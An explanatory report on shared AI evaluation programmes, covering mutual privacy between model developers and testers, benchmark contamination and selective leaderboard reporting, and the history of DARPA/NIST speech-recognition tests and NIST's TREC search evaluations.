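# Shared evaluation programmes in which AI developers and academic groups test systems without sharing models

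## Who holds the test, who holds the model, and why both stay private

In a shared evaluation programme, several organisations test their artificial intelligence (AI) systems on the same tasks. An outside body, called the coordinator, sets the tasks and scores the answers. The coordinator may be a government laboratory, a university group or an industry association. The participants are the companies and academic groups whose systems take the test. Researchers in speech recognition and text search have worked this way for decades, and the practice has since spread to other fields, including the testing of large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text.

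Participants in such a programme do not share their models with one another, and many do not share them with the coordinator either. The coordinator usually keeps some of the test private. How much the coordinator learns about the models, and participants about the test, depends mostly on who runs the model and on whose computers.

### The parts of a programme

The coordinator writes or collects the tasks and keeps a held-out test, meaning one whose questions or correct answers participants cannot see before scoring. It also publishes rules on what counts as a valid answer, which tools a system may use, how many attempts it gets and how its score will be computed. A run is one system's complete set of answers to one test. After the deadline, the coordinator scores all the runs by the same method and publishes the results, sometimes with the questions.

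Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a strict version of this procedure, modelled on the international school olympiads. Even the type of task stays secret until the event. Participants enter a frozen submission, a system they stop changing before the test items are revealed. The coordinator runs every entry through the same testing software, and releases the tasks and the scoring code once the results are out. Before the event, the coordinator also publishes a digital fingerprint of the encrypted test, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the file. Outsiders can therefore check that the coordinator did not swap the questions after seeing the entries. Most of the protection comes from making participants commit to a system before they see the tasks, so that they cannot tune it to them.

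### Four ways to bring a model and a test together

In output submission, the coordinator sends out the test inputs, and each participant runs its own system on them and returns only the answers. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the standard method in computer science and says it is popular because it takes little organising. But the coordinator has to release the test inputs early, and nobody can reproduce a result later because the participant never shares the system that produced it.

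In model submission, the participant instead packages its system, for instance as a virtual machine (a self-contained software copy of a computer), and the coordinator runs it next to the test data, so the developers never need to see the data. Hanbury and colleagues explain that coordinators turned to this method when data were too large to send, changed too fast, or were confidential, as medical records are. With a commercial language model, the participant would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

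With query access, the model stays on its owner's computers. The tester sends it questions and gets answers through an application programming interface (API). Most outside testing of commercial models works this way.

In joint execution, the two sides put the model and the test into a sealed environment that neither can inspect. One example is a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it.

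| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What the developer learns about the test | What the tester learns about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output submission | The participant | All the questions, though not the reference answers | The answers, and nothing certain about how they came about |
| Model submission | The coordinator | The score, and whatever the coordinator publishes | Potentially everything, since it holds a working copy |
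| Query access | The owner, at the tester's request | Potentially every question, in readable form | The answers, and sometimes the probabilities behind them |
| Joint execution | A sealed environment | Only the results that both sides agreed to release | Only the results that both sides agreed to release |

### Why developers keep their models

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give several reasons why developers keep their models private. The first is financial. Training one of the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars when they wrote, and a leak would give the product away. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned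 how a leading model works would save a good deal of money. Another reason is misuse, since someone who steals the weights can run the model without the owner's oversight or safeguards.

As well as the weights, owners have a reason to withhold the probability that a model gives to each possible next word, because outsiders can use these probabilities to work out parts of the model's internal design. Testers would like to see them because they could then reach a reliable average with fewer repeated questions. Owners rarely share weights for a test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no external tester who has received a leading model's weights unencrypted so that a test could stay secret.

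### Why testers keep their questions

The test stays private mainly to prevent contamination, which happens when test items get into a model's training data and raise its score even if the model is no more capable. Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, so a published test can end up in the training data by accident.

The company Scale AI made an early attempt to measure the damage. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared each model's accuracy on GSM8k, a popular public test of school arithmetic, with its accuracy on GSM1k, a fresh set of problems they had people write in the same style. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, the largest drop on the fresh problems was 13%. The revised version used a slightly smaller set of 1,205 problems and allowed models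 longer answers, because the earlier limit had cut some off mid-solution. Its largest drop was 8%. The 13% figure is still cited, for example by Cruz and Aji, but the 8% figure supersedes it.

The new problems do not seem to have been harder, since people given fifteen minutes solved an average of 4.36 of them, against 4.07 of the old ones. The most capable models of the day did almost as well on the new problems as on the old. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the explanation that strong models could solve new problems of this difficulty whether or not they had seen the old ones.

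That comparison allowed only inferences about what the models had seen. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled it in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test portion of MATH, a set of competition problems, into the training text. Up to about 10 copies, scores stayed near those of clean models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions and had learned no mathematics that they could use elsewhere.

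A more sensitive measure picked up much smaller doses. Loss is a number for how badly a model predicts a text, here the reference solutions, and lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the usual formula for how loss L falls as training compute C grows:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. E was 3.594 with clean training data and 0.0347 with 316 copies of the test in the training data. A single copy brought almost all of the models below 3.594, so if the formula holds, no amount of extra compute on clean data would have matched their loss.

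It is unclear how far this applies to commercial systems. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters (individual weights), tiny by current standards. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests the problem grows with size. But further training on fresh text weakened the effect, and commercial developers train on a great deal of text.

Rewording is not a safe remedy either. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each, where the right choice depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Models that had seen the fact in training scored between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points higher than models that had not, and most of the advantage remained when the tasks were paraphrased or restructured. The two experiments are compatible because changing the numbers makes a memorised solution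 useless, but a leaked fact about the answer still helps when the question is reworded.

Evidence from working systems has become much more direct since 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of a public programming test used across the industry. The company probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce reference solutions or exact task wording for at least some of the problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and called for privately written tests. The finding also makes it somewhat less reassuring that the leading models appeared uncontaminated on GSM1k.

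Then in November *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) described models that reproduce test items from memory. The researchers gave four publicly available models a few solved examples and one question, and let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then produced other items from the same test, complete with their answers. Across many trials it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, against 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 tests, giving no credit for items it had reproduced. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. This correction is severe, since a model might have solved some of those items anyway, but the public scores can no longer be used to rank the four models fairly.

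The same study found traces of leaked grading rules. While solving 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote out requirements that were in the hidden checks but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on 1 task.

### The argument for privacy on both sides

Each side has good reasons for secrecy, but each also needs something from the other. Bucknall and colleagues express this conflict in set notation, with M for the model owner and E for the evaluator. Each has a private set, P, of things it wants to withhold, and a required set, R, of things it needs from the other side. A privacy problem arises if the evaluator requires something the owner wants to withhold (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty), or if the owner requires something the evaluator wants to withhold (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual.

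Evaluators need to know things that model owners withhold, including exactly which version they are testing, whether its training data overlap with the test, and what the model can do with its safeguards removed. An owner doesn't need to read the questions for its model to be tested, but it does want assurance that the testers keep to the agreed limits and handle their access securely. The obvious way to get this assurance is to monitor what the testers type, which exposes the questions.

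In the authors' view, current practice protects the model's owner far better than the tester. With query access, the tester's questions reach the owner's computers in readable form. Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store the questions sent to a model, but it is unclear whether outside evaluators get it or whether anyone could verify it. Some test-makers therefore withhold part of their tests. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to commercial models through APIs, so they never sent a few of the finished problems to anyone, which would help them detect a leak later. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, keep one "semi-private" set for commercial models and a fully private set that they do not expose to commercial APIs. Evaluators cannot insist on more protection, because the testing is voluntary and a developer who dislikes the terms can decline.

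There are two serious objections to keeping tests private. One is that secret tests are hard to criticise, so a bad test could pass for a good one. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that secrecy could be limited to tests that need it. Releasing the questions after scoring, as Cruz and Aji propose, would answer the objection more fully but require a new test each time. The other objection is that developers know their models best and could help testers find more. Anthropic made this point after an early outside audit of one of its models. Bucknall and colleagues accept it but would rather give testers more access and information than show developers the test, even if testers then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

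One remedy they suggest is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and passes on to each side only what it needs. A coordinator who runs submitted models on secret questions does roughly this job. However, owners would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

### When participants run their own systems

Output submission requires the least from developers, but it also leaves the most room for a misleading score. Test items can leak, and developers can use undisclosed human help or a special system to produce the outputs, or report results selectively.

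Leaked test questions are the most direct form of contamination. Participants have to receive the questions to answer them, so the questions stay secret only until the test is first run. A coordinator who wants to repeat the test needs new ones.

The coordinator sees only the answers, so a participant could use undisclosed help. A person may have corrected the answers, or the participant may have used a special system, tuned for the test or given far more computing time than any customer would get. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would not need software to detect the test, since it normally knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. Query access has the same weakness, because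 the tester cannot see which model is answering.

Selective reporting means testing many versions of a system and disclosing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented it on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and the site let a few favoured companies withhold scores they did not like. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same site, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind the problem. Suppose ten variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with standard deviation σ. The best of the ten will score on average about 1.5σ above the true level, and the best of 27 about 2σ. This happens even if no questions leak, so keeping the test private does not prevent it. The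 remedies are to limit entries, publish every score, or have outsiders audit what participants did.

### Dangerous models and dangerous questions

Keeping a model private can also be a matter of public safety. Some models could help people do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems, and anyone with a copy of the weights could use them that way. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing that model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. If a developer has made no such cut, submitting its model for testing puts another copy somewhere a thief could break in.

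To find out whether a system knows too much about pathogens or cyberattacks, specialists have to write questions that may themselves contain sensitive knowledge. Such knowledge is dangerous whichever model is being tested. Under output submission, every participant would receive the questions, and under query access, they would be readable on the developer's computers. The coordinator also cannot publish them afterwards, so outsiders cannot check the test as easily as they can check openly released ones. Correct answers can be as sensitive as the questions, particularly from a model with its safeguards off, so somebody has to guard the results too.

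Evaluation is hardest when both the test and the model must stay private. The developer cannot safely share the weights and the tester cannot safely share the questions, so one has to trust the other, or both have to trust a third party or a sealed machine.

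## Speech recognition tests run by DARPA and NIST from the 1980s

Much of the present form of output submission comes from speech recognition, the conversion of recorded speech into written words. In the mid-1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began paying groups to build speech recognisers and run them on common tests. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a government laboratory later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), coordinated the work.

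### Pierce's criticism and the lean years

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal, writing that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment." Liberman (2010) recounts in *Fred Jelinek* that Pierce thought glamour had blinded both funders and researchers. He complained that people built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from them.

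Pierce's letter also contained a technical argument, which Furui (2015) summarises in *Whither Speech Recognition?* People catch only a small part of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. Native English speakers can follow a conversation on a noisy train that a fluent foreign speaker cannot. Pierce concluded that a general dictation machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

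Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for several years. According to Liberman, most other American groups left the field or kept to small problems, such as single words from a short list spoken by one known person. Liberman puts this down to Pierce's letter, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because in 1971 ARPA (DARPA's name at the time) started a six-year project on speech understanding. Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group from 1972, was unimpressed by how that project ended. ARPA declared it a success because it "met its goals", Jelinek (2009) recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. The participants had also measured the difficulty of their task by the average number of words that could come next, which Jelinek considered a false measure. IBM's group replaced it with perplexity:

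PP = 2^H

H is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. Jelinek put the perplexity of the ARPA task at 2, which means it was about as hard as choosing between two equally likely words at each step. After the project ended, the government funded little speech recognition research until the mid-1980s.

IBM meanwhile treated recognition as a problem in probability. Given the sound A, its recogniser looked for the word sequence W that maximised

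P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, which IBM estimated by counting three-word sequences in a body of text. This was a crude version of the guessing from context that Pierce had described. The group could also change one part of the system, rerun it on the same recordings and count the errors. In Liberman's view, this made the work the kind of experiment Pierce had found missing.

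### The restart at DARPA

Liberman credits the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne with applying this idea to a whole research programme in 1986. Every group would use the same training and test material and be scored by an automatic measure chosen in advance, an approach Liberman calls the "common task method". DARPA seems to have adopted it at first to persuade sceptics that it would not fund glamour and deceit again.

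Documents from the time suggest that more people were involved. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, names a Commander Sears as manager of the speech programme. The plans also predate 1986. David Pallett of NBS, who wrote the test procedures, had published a method for assessing recognisers in 1985, and his *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) cites a DARPA planning draft from December 1985. Jelinek approached DARPA directly in 1987, when he asked Wayne's superior for a large shared collection of American language data. That request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania.

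### How the tests worked in 1987 and 1988

The first task, Resource Management, had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and consisted of questions and commands about naval ships. Jelinek gives the example "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" The research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) wrote 2,200 sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them aloud. About half of the recordings were for training and half for testing. NBS gave training recordings to BBN and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), the two groups in the first test.

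NBS sent both groups the test recordings in the last week of February 1987. The recordings included 100 sentences for speaker-independent systems, which transcribe people whose voices they were not trained on, and another 100 for speaker-dependent systems, which train on the voice they will later transcribe. Each group ran its own recogniser twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could follow which, and once with any of the 1,000 or so words allowed to come next. Nothing else changed between the runs. Pallett's rules forbade tuning a system through repeated runs on the test recordings.

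Three people also visited both sites and read 30 sentences each into a microphone. The recognisers were so slow that they returned results for only three to five sentences per session while the speaker waited. BBN reported its results at the March workshop, and CMU reported its own about a month later. The groups then gave their data to NBS for analysis.

Scoring was a weak point of this first round because each group used its own software, and the groups did not agree on what counted as a word. For example, the official word list had "San-Diego" as one word, but BBN's system produced two words. NBS therefore combined the best features of several groups' programs into one scoring program, which it sent out for the next test in October 1987.

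By June 1988 the test procedure was much stricter. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) describes a test of 300 recordings, 25 from each of 12 speakers. Both kinds of system received the same recordings, so their results could be compared. Researchers agreed on a standard set of 72 training speakers, none of whom were in the test. NBS held back more recordings for later years and dropped the live sessions, which had taken a lot of work.

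The tests still depended heavily on trust. The groups ran the NBS scoring program themselves, so they needed the correct transcripts, and they made their output available to NBS only afterwards. In 1987 BBN and CMU also had the full list of sentences in advance, and Pallett acknowledged that some of their grammars were adapted to it, including the test sentences. Today this would count as contamination, even though the recordings were new to the systems. The groups kept their working recognisers, but they had to document their grammars, system designs and hardware, and they presented their methods to one another at the workshops.

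### Word error rate

The scoring program lined up each output with the correct transcript in the way that gave the lowest total penalty, and then counted three kinds of error. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra one. With N words in the correct transcript,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a recogniser is given the Galveston question, which has eight words, and returns "How many ships are in the Galveston May". It has substituted "are" for "were", inserted "the" and deleted "3rd". These three errors give a word error rate of 3/8, or 37.5%, although the recogniser got six of the eight words right.

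Pallett gives typical figures for the best systems of October 1987, which used a grammar: 2.5% substitutions, 2.5% insertions and 1.5% deletions, for a word error rate of 6.5%. A bad case without a grammar had 78% substitutions, 75% insertions and 1.5% deletions, for a word error rate of 154.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert extra words.

The measure was also inaccurate for very poor recognisers. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, simulated such recognisers and found that the alignment program undercounted their errors because it tended to count a deletion and an insertion together as one substitution. In one simulation the true error rate was about 181%, but the program would have reported about 154%. The discrepancy was tiny for good recognisers.

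### What happened to the error rates

When systems became good at one task, DARPA and NIST moved on to a harder one, so the error rates do not form a single downward trend. Pallett (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, describes plans to move from questions about ships and air travel to a large-vocabulary collection based on the *Wall Street Journal*. Later tests used telephone conversations and broadcast news.

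*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest word error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. The comparison is imperfect because only one of the two 1998 test sets came from the same period of broadcasts as the previous year's. Those systems had no limit on computing time. Among systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording, the lowest rate was 16.1%. These rates are well above the 6.5% of 1987, but the earlier recognisers were tested only on carefully read sentences, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a grammar that ruled out most of the wrong answers.

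Makhoul and Schwartz (1994) reported in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* that word error rates had fallen more than fivefold over the decade to 1994. They considered shared recordings and standard test procedures important to this improvement. *Speech Recognition* (2013), a handbook chapter, gives a typical word error rate of 5–10% for dictated newspaper text.

NIST also had to decide how to handle mistakes that participants found after scoring. In the telephone speech results of March 2000, NIST (2000) kept a faulty BBN run on the list under a name that marked it as a bug, and added the corrected run in a later release, so readers could tell which results came from a second attempt. This only partly guards against selective reporting, because it does not show how many versions a group tried privately.

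### Why the method may have worked

Liberman explains this mostly by how the research was organised. Newcomers no longer had to invent a task and pay for recordings before starting work. Groups working on the same problem could compare methods and adopt what had helped others. Most of the improvements were small, but over decades they made speech recognition usable in many applications, without any major breakthrough. DARPA could also show its funders gradual progress long before there was a product to sell, which helped sustain the funding. It later extended the approach to other language problems, including text search, where the TREC programme has compared systems by their output since 1992.

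Some researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. They came to accept it, at least in practice. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) note in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that groups went from getting official results twice a year to testing their own experiments every hour.

It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the tests. Makhoul and Schwartz also credit better statistical models, better search methods and faster computers, and there was no similar research programme without common tests to compare this one with. Both men had worked on BBN's recogniser, so they were judging tests in which their own group had done well. The case that the tests guarded against inflated claims is stronger, because it does not depend on what caused the progress. In the live sessions of 1987, error rates for the visiting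 speakers were similar to those for the recorded ones, but higher than for some of the highly experienced speakers whom certain sites used in demonstrations. A funder who had seen only the demonstrations would have overestimated the systems' accuracy.

### Objections

The tasks can be criticised as artificial. Until the mid-1990s, most research used planned speech recorded in laboratories or quiet offices. Spontaneous conversation varies more in sound and produces more errors, according to the 2013 handbook chapter. The programme responded by starting with tasks that were barely manageable and making them harder, as it did with telephone calls and news broadcasts. This helped, but *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021) still found that systems with impressive test results struggled to match them in other uses.

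Common tests may also push everyone towards the same methods. At the March 1987 workshop, CMU presented a system with more than 150 pronunciation rules, MIT researchers described models of the ear, and BBN used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and learn from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. By 1994 Makhoul and Schwartz were calling hidden Markov models the mathematical backbone of the field's advances. A group trying a new idea risked scoring worse than its rivals for several years. Copying narrowed the range of methods, but it also allowed small gains to build up, and convergence is not a fault if the shared method is better. Neural networks, then a side interest, later took over, and it is unclear whether the tests delayed them.

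The last objection is that people mistake a good score for understanding. Word error rate gives every word the same weight, as Pallett knew, so dropping "the" counts as much as getting a ship's name wrong. Missing "the"s made up a large share of good systems' errors and usually didn't change the meaning, but the NBS rules let groups report such harmless errors separately only as a supplement to the main score. This kept judgement out of the scoring, but it meant the score gave little indication of whether a system would be useful to a naval officer.

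Raji and colleagues object less to tests like these, which covered a narrow practical task, than to later ones that researchers treat as measures of general ability in language or vision. They say the later tests lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure what people say they measure. In their view, the common task method can then promote the "glamour and deceit" it was supposed to prevent.

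## TREC: search systems compared by their output since 1992

Around 1990 Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager who had helped introduce common tests in speech recognition, wanted something similar for text search. He asked Donna Harman, a search researcher at NIST, to build a large collection of documents. Harman suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop where research groups could compare their methods. The workshop became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run every year since 1992. TREC is probably the most developed government example of output submission.

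Before TREC, researchers could test search systems only on small collections. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, report that the largest collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, while the first TREC had roughly 750,000. The lack of large collections had held back commercial use. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton of Cornell University urged the search company DIALOG to adopt statistical ranking methods, but DIALOG hesitated because nobody had tried them on a large collection. Harman wanted to show that these methods worked at a realistic scale. Language Log's *TREC* (2025) describes the scramble to find enough text, which arrived by the truckload on magnetic tapes in incompatible formats.

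### The yearly cycle

TREC has several tracks. Each covers one kind of search and has its own documents and coordinators, who are mostly university researchers. According to *How to TREC*, NIST's guide for participants, teams register by March and receive the documents and some practice questions in spring. The final questions, which TREC calls topics, arrive two or three weeks before the deadline. A topic describes what somebody wants to know, and participants decide how to turn it into a search.

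Each participant runs its system on the topics and returns a run, typically a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents per topic. The participant must also declare whether the run is automatic or manual, and NIST has no other evidence of which it is. A run counts as manual if a person did anything to turn the topic into a query, even a small adjustment (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*).

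Assessors hired by NIST, most of them retired intelligence analysts, then judge whether documents are relevant. NIST uses these judgements to score the runs and returns the results around the end of September. Participants write up their methods in October and meet in November to discuss what worked and what failed. Outsiders get the papers some months later.

This order of events makes cheating harder. Participants see the topics before they submit, but the correct answers cannot leak because the assessors have not produced them yet. For the same reason, a team that privately tries twenty versions of its system cannot use official scores to pick the one that happened to do best. According to NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026, all submitted runs go into a public archive under the participant's name, so teams cannot hide a poor result.

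### Pooling

Judging 750,000 documents for each of 50 topics would take 37.5 million judgements, too many for people to make. TREC therefore uses pooling, a method that the British researchers Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975 but never had the money to carry out. Participants rank their runs in the order they would like NIST to judge them. NIST takes the same number of runs from each participant and merges the top documents from those runs into a pool. Assessors judge only the pool, and every document outside it counts as not relevant.

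Suppose systems A, B and C take part, and NIST pools the top two documents from each. A's list begins d1, d2, d3; B's begins d2, d4, d1; and C's begins d1, d5, d4. The pool is then d1, d2, d4 and d5. The assessor judges all of these relevant except d5.

TREC's basic measures are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of the known relevant documents that the system retrieved. Over the first three places, B has a precision of 3/3. A has 2/3 because no assessor read d3, its third document.

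Now suppose that somebody later tests a new system, D, on the same collection. Its list begins d6, d7, d1, and all three documents are in fact relevant. But d6 and d7 were never in the pool, so D's official precision is 1/3. If D had taken part from the start, both documents would have been judged:

| System | First three documents | Precision, D not in pool | Precision, D in pool | Recall, D not in pool | Recall, D in pool |
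|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | d1, d2, d3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| B | d2, d4, d1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| C | d1, d5, d4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| D | d6, d7, d1 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

Participants therefore help to build the test they are taking. In *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, Soboroff describes their runs as a way to find which parts of the data to label. Even a weak system can be useful if it finds relevant documents that the others miss, as D does here.

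How much a real newcomer's score drops depends on the collection. Soboroff and Awad describe a 1998 check by the computer scientist Justin Zobel. He rescored each run as if its team had never entered, by deleting the relevant documents that only that run had found. On the 1996 collection, contributing to the pool had raised a run's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. On the 1994 collection, the average was 2.2%. Relevant documents were missing from the pools, but their absence hurt all the runs about equally.

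Those results are reassuring mainly for new systems that resemble those that contributed to the pool. They also depend on the pool being deep enough. In 2005 the pools were shallow for the size of the collection, and documents of one type filled them, so the scores were unfair to systems that retrieved other types. NIST has since tried several less laborious ways of choosing which documents to judge. Each can bias the test further towards the systems that took part, make it harder to organise, or both.

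### What participants sign

Participants and anyone who wants access to the archive of results must sign NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*. It bans the use of TREC results in advertisements and in press releases to organisations with national or international coverage. Websites, marketing leaflets and local newsletters may mention results if they make accurate claims, state the measures used and refer to the full proceedings. Scientific papers must explain the limits of the test.

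The agreement also bars participants from comparing themselves with another named team on an individual test. Any formal comparison between systems needs a test of statistical significance, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Participants can compare their results informally with baselines or general trends as long as they say the comparison is informal. They must send NIST a copy of whatever they publish about the results, and NIST may exclude organisations from future TRECs if they break "the terms or spirit" of the agreement.

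Exclusion is the only penalty in the agreement, and it would not deter a company that had no plans to return. NIST's guidance is also inconsistent. *How to TREC* tells newcomers that they may not use results in any advertising, recruiting or publicity, although the agreement allows accurate claims in marketing literature.

TREC's rules make taking part less risky for a company. It never has to hand over its software, and if it does badly, its rivals cannot use the score in advertisements. It also gets a test that would be expensive to build alone, and it sees the other teams' papers before the public does. A representative of one fairly large search firm told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had kept the firm from pursuing several lines of research that had already failed for others.

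TREC scores are a poor guide to products because the systems tested may not be the ones on sale. NIST warns in its *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* that a company may enter a research prototype, or may deliberately weaken one part of its system to concentrate on another.

The rules do not attract every company. Most of the 73 groups that took part in 2025 were from universities and research institutes, though GE Healthcare, Ricoh and Toyota Connected also took part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list of participants.

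### What TREC was worth by 2009

NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate the economic value of TREC's work from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues, who did the study, first considered asking researchers how much money TREC had saved them, but this was impractical because many could not say what they would have done without it. They instead used contingent valuation, which asks people directly what something is worth to them. Environmental economists use this method for things without a market price, such as clean air.

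An online survey named an amount, Y, and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much value to the respondent's organisation. The amount came from a formula:

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the yearly cost of joining the Linguistic Data Consortium, about $20,000 for a university and $200,000 for a company. N is the number of staff working on search, R is the share of them whose work the respondent knows, V is the yearly cost of one such worker (about $146,000), and X is the number of years the organisation has used TREC's resources. P is a percentage that starts at 50. For a company with ten researchers, all of whose work the respondent knows, and five years of use, the starting amount would be about $4.7 million. Respondents who said yes were asked again with P at 70%, and those who said no with P at 25%, and so on until their answer changed.

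The survey drew 404 responses, but the estimate uses only the 93 from people at US organisations, including 28 in companies and 61 in universities. Over the whole period, TREC had cost about $29 million to run, mostly government money, and participants had spent about $1 million on fees and travel. The respondents' organisations valued it at $105 million. Scaling this up to other American organisations by their research spending gave $153 million. After discounting costs and benefits by 7% a year, Rowe and colleagues estimated $3.35 in benefits for every dollar spent, or $5.07 with the other American organisations included.

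These figures are better read as a sign that users valued TREC highly than as a measured return. The researchers recruited partly through TREC's own mailing list. They acknowledge that people who had benefited were more likely to answer, and that the first amount in such a bidding game can influence the final one. The ratio would be lower if the costs included the time participants spent preparing their entries, but the estimate also leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, but the researchers considered this too uncertain to include. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told them that TREC had influenced web search less from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of search companies in size.

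There is also some technical evidence of progress. The developers of SMART, a search system from Cornell, ran each year's improved version on the original 1992 test and found gains of 20 to 25% a year up to 1997. But by then they had known the 1992 answers for several years, and nobody can tell how fast SMART would have improved without TREC.

### The Legal Track

Some respondents wanted TREC to offer more specialised tasks, in chemistry or medicine for example. TREC had already done this for law. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, and a large company may have to search millions of memos and emails. The Legal Track ran from 2006 to 2011 and drew 6 to 17 groups a year.

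Lawyers helped to design TREC's Legal Track and wrote imaginary complaints and requests for documents. Participants searched about seven million documents that tobacco companies had released because of litigation. For each request, lawyers playing the two sides negotiated a Boolean query, a set of search terms joined by AND, OR and NOT, because lawyers usually searched this way. In 2007 the coordinators estimated that the negotiated queries found only about 22% of the relevant documents on average.

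From 2008, an interactive task resembled a real lawsuit more closely. A senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant to each request, as the lead lawyer in a lawsuit would. Participants could question this lawyer while they worked and could later appeal against the assessors' judgements, but appeals corrected mistakes only in the judgements that a team chose to contest. Participants also had to divide the documents into relevant and irrelevant rather than rank them, because a company in a lawsuit has to hand over a definite set.

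Of the 32 survey respondents who had used the Legal Track's resources, 38% called them very important to their research, compared with 77% for TREC's original search task. But the respondents were search researchers, and the track was also meant to be useful to lawyers.

### Systems that write answers

Many search systems now write an answer instead of returning a list. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents and a language model uses them to write a reply with citations. The RAG track drew 23 groups in 2025, the most of any of the ten tracks. Others covered video, shopping, biomedical questions and films that the searcher only partly remembers. In the Million LLM track, systems had to predict which of many language models would answer a question best. To produce hard questions, NIST's assessors kept rewriting them until three current models all failed.

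Written answers take more work to judge. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 105 topics, each a few sentences long, and answers of up to 400 words. Assessors list "nuggets", facts that a good answer should contain, such as that athletes' pay is highly unequal. They check which nuggets an answer covers and whether the documents it cites support its sentences. This catches some invented claims, but Soboroff and Awad admit that it ignores presentation, so shuffling an answer's sentences would not change its score.

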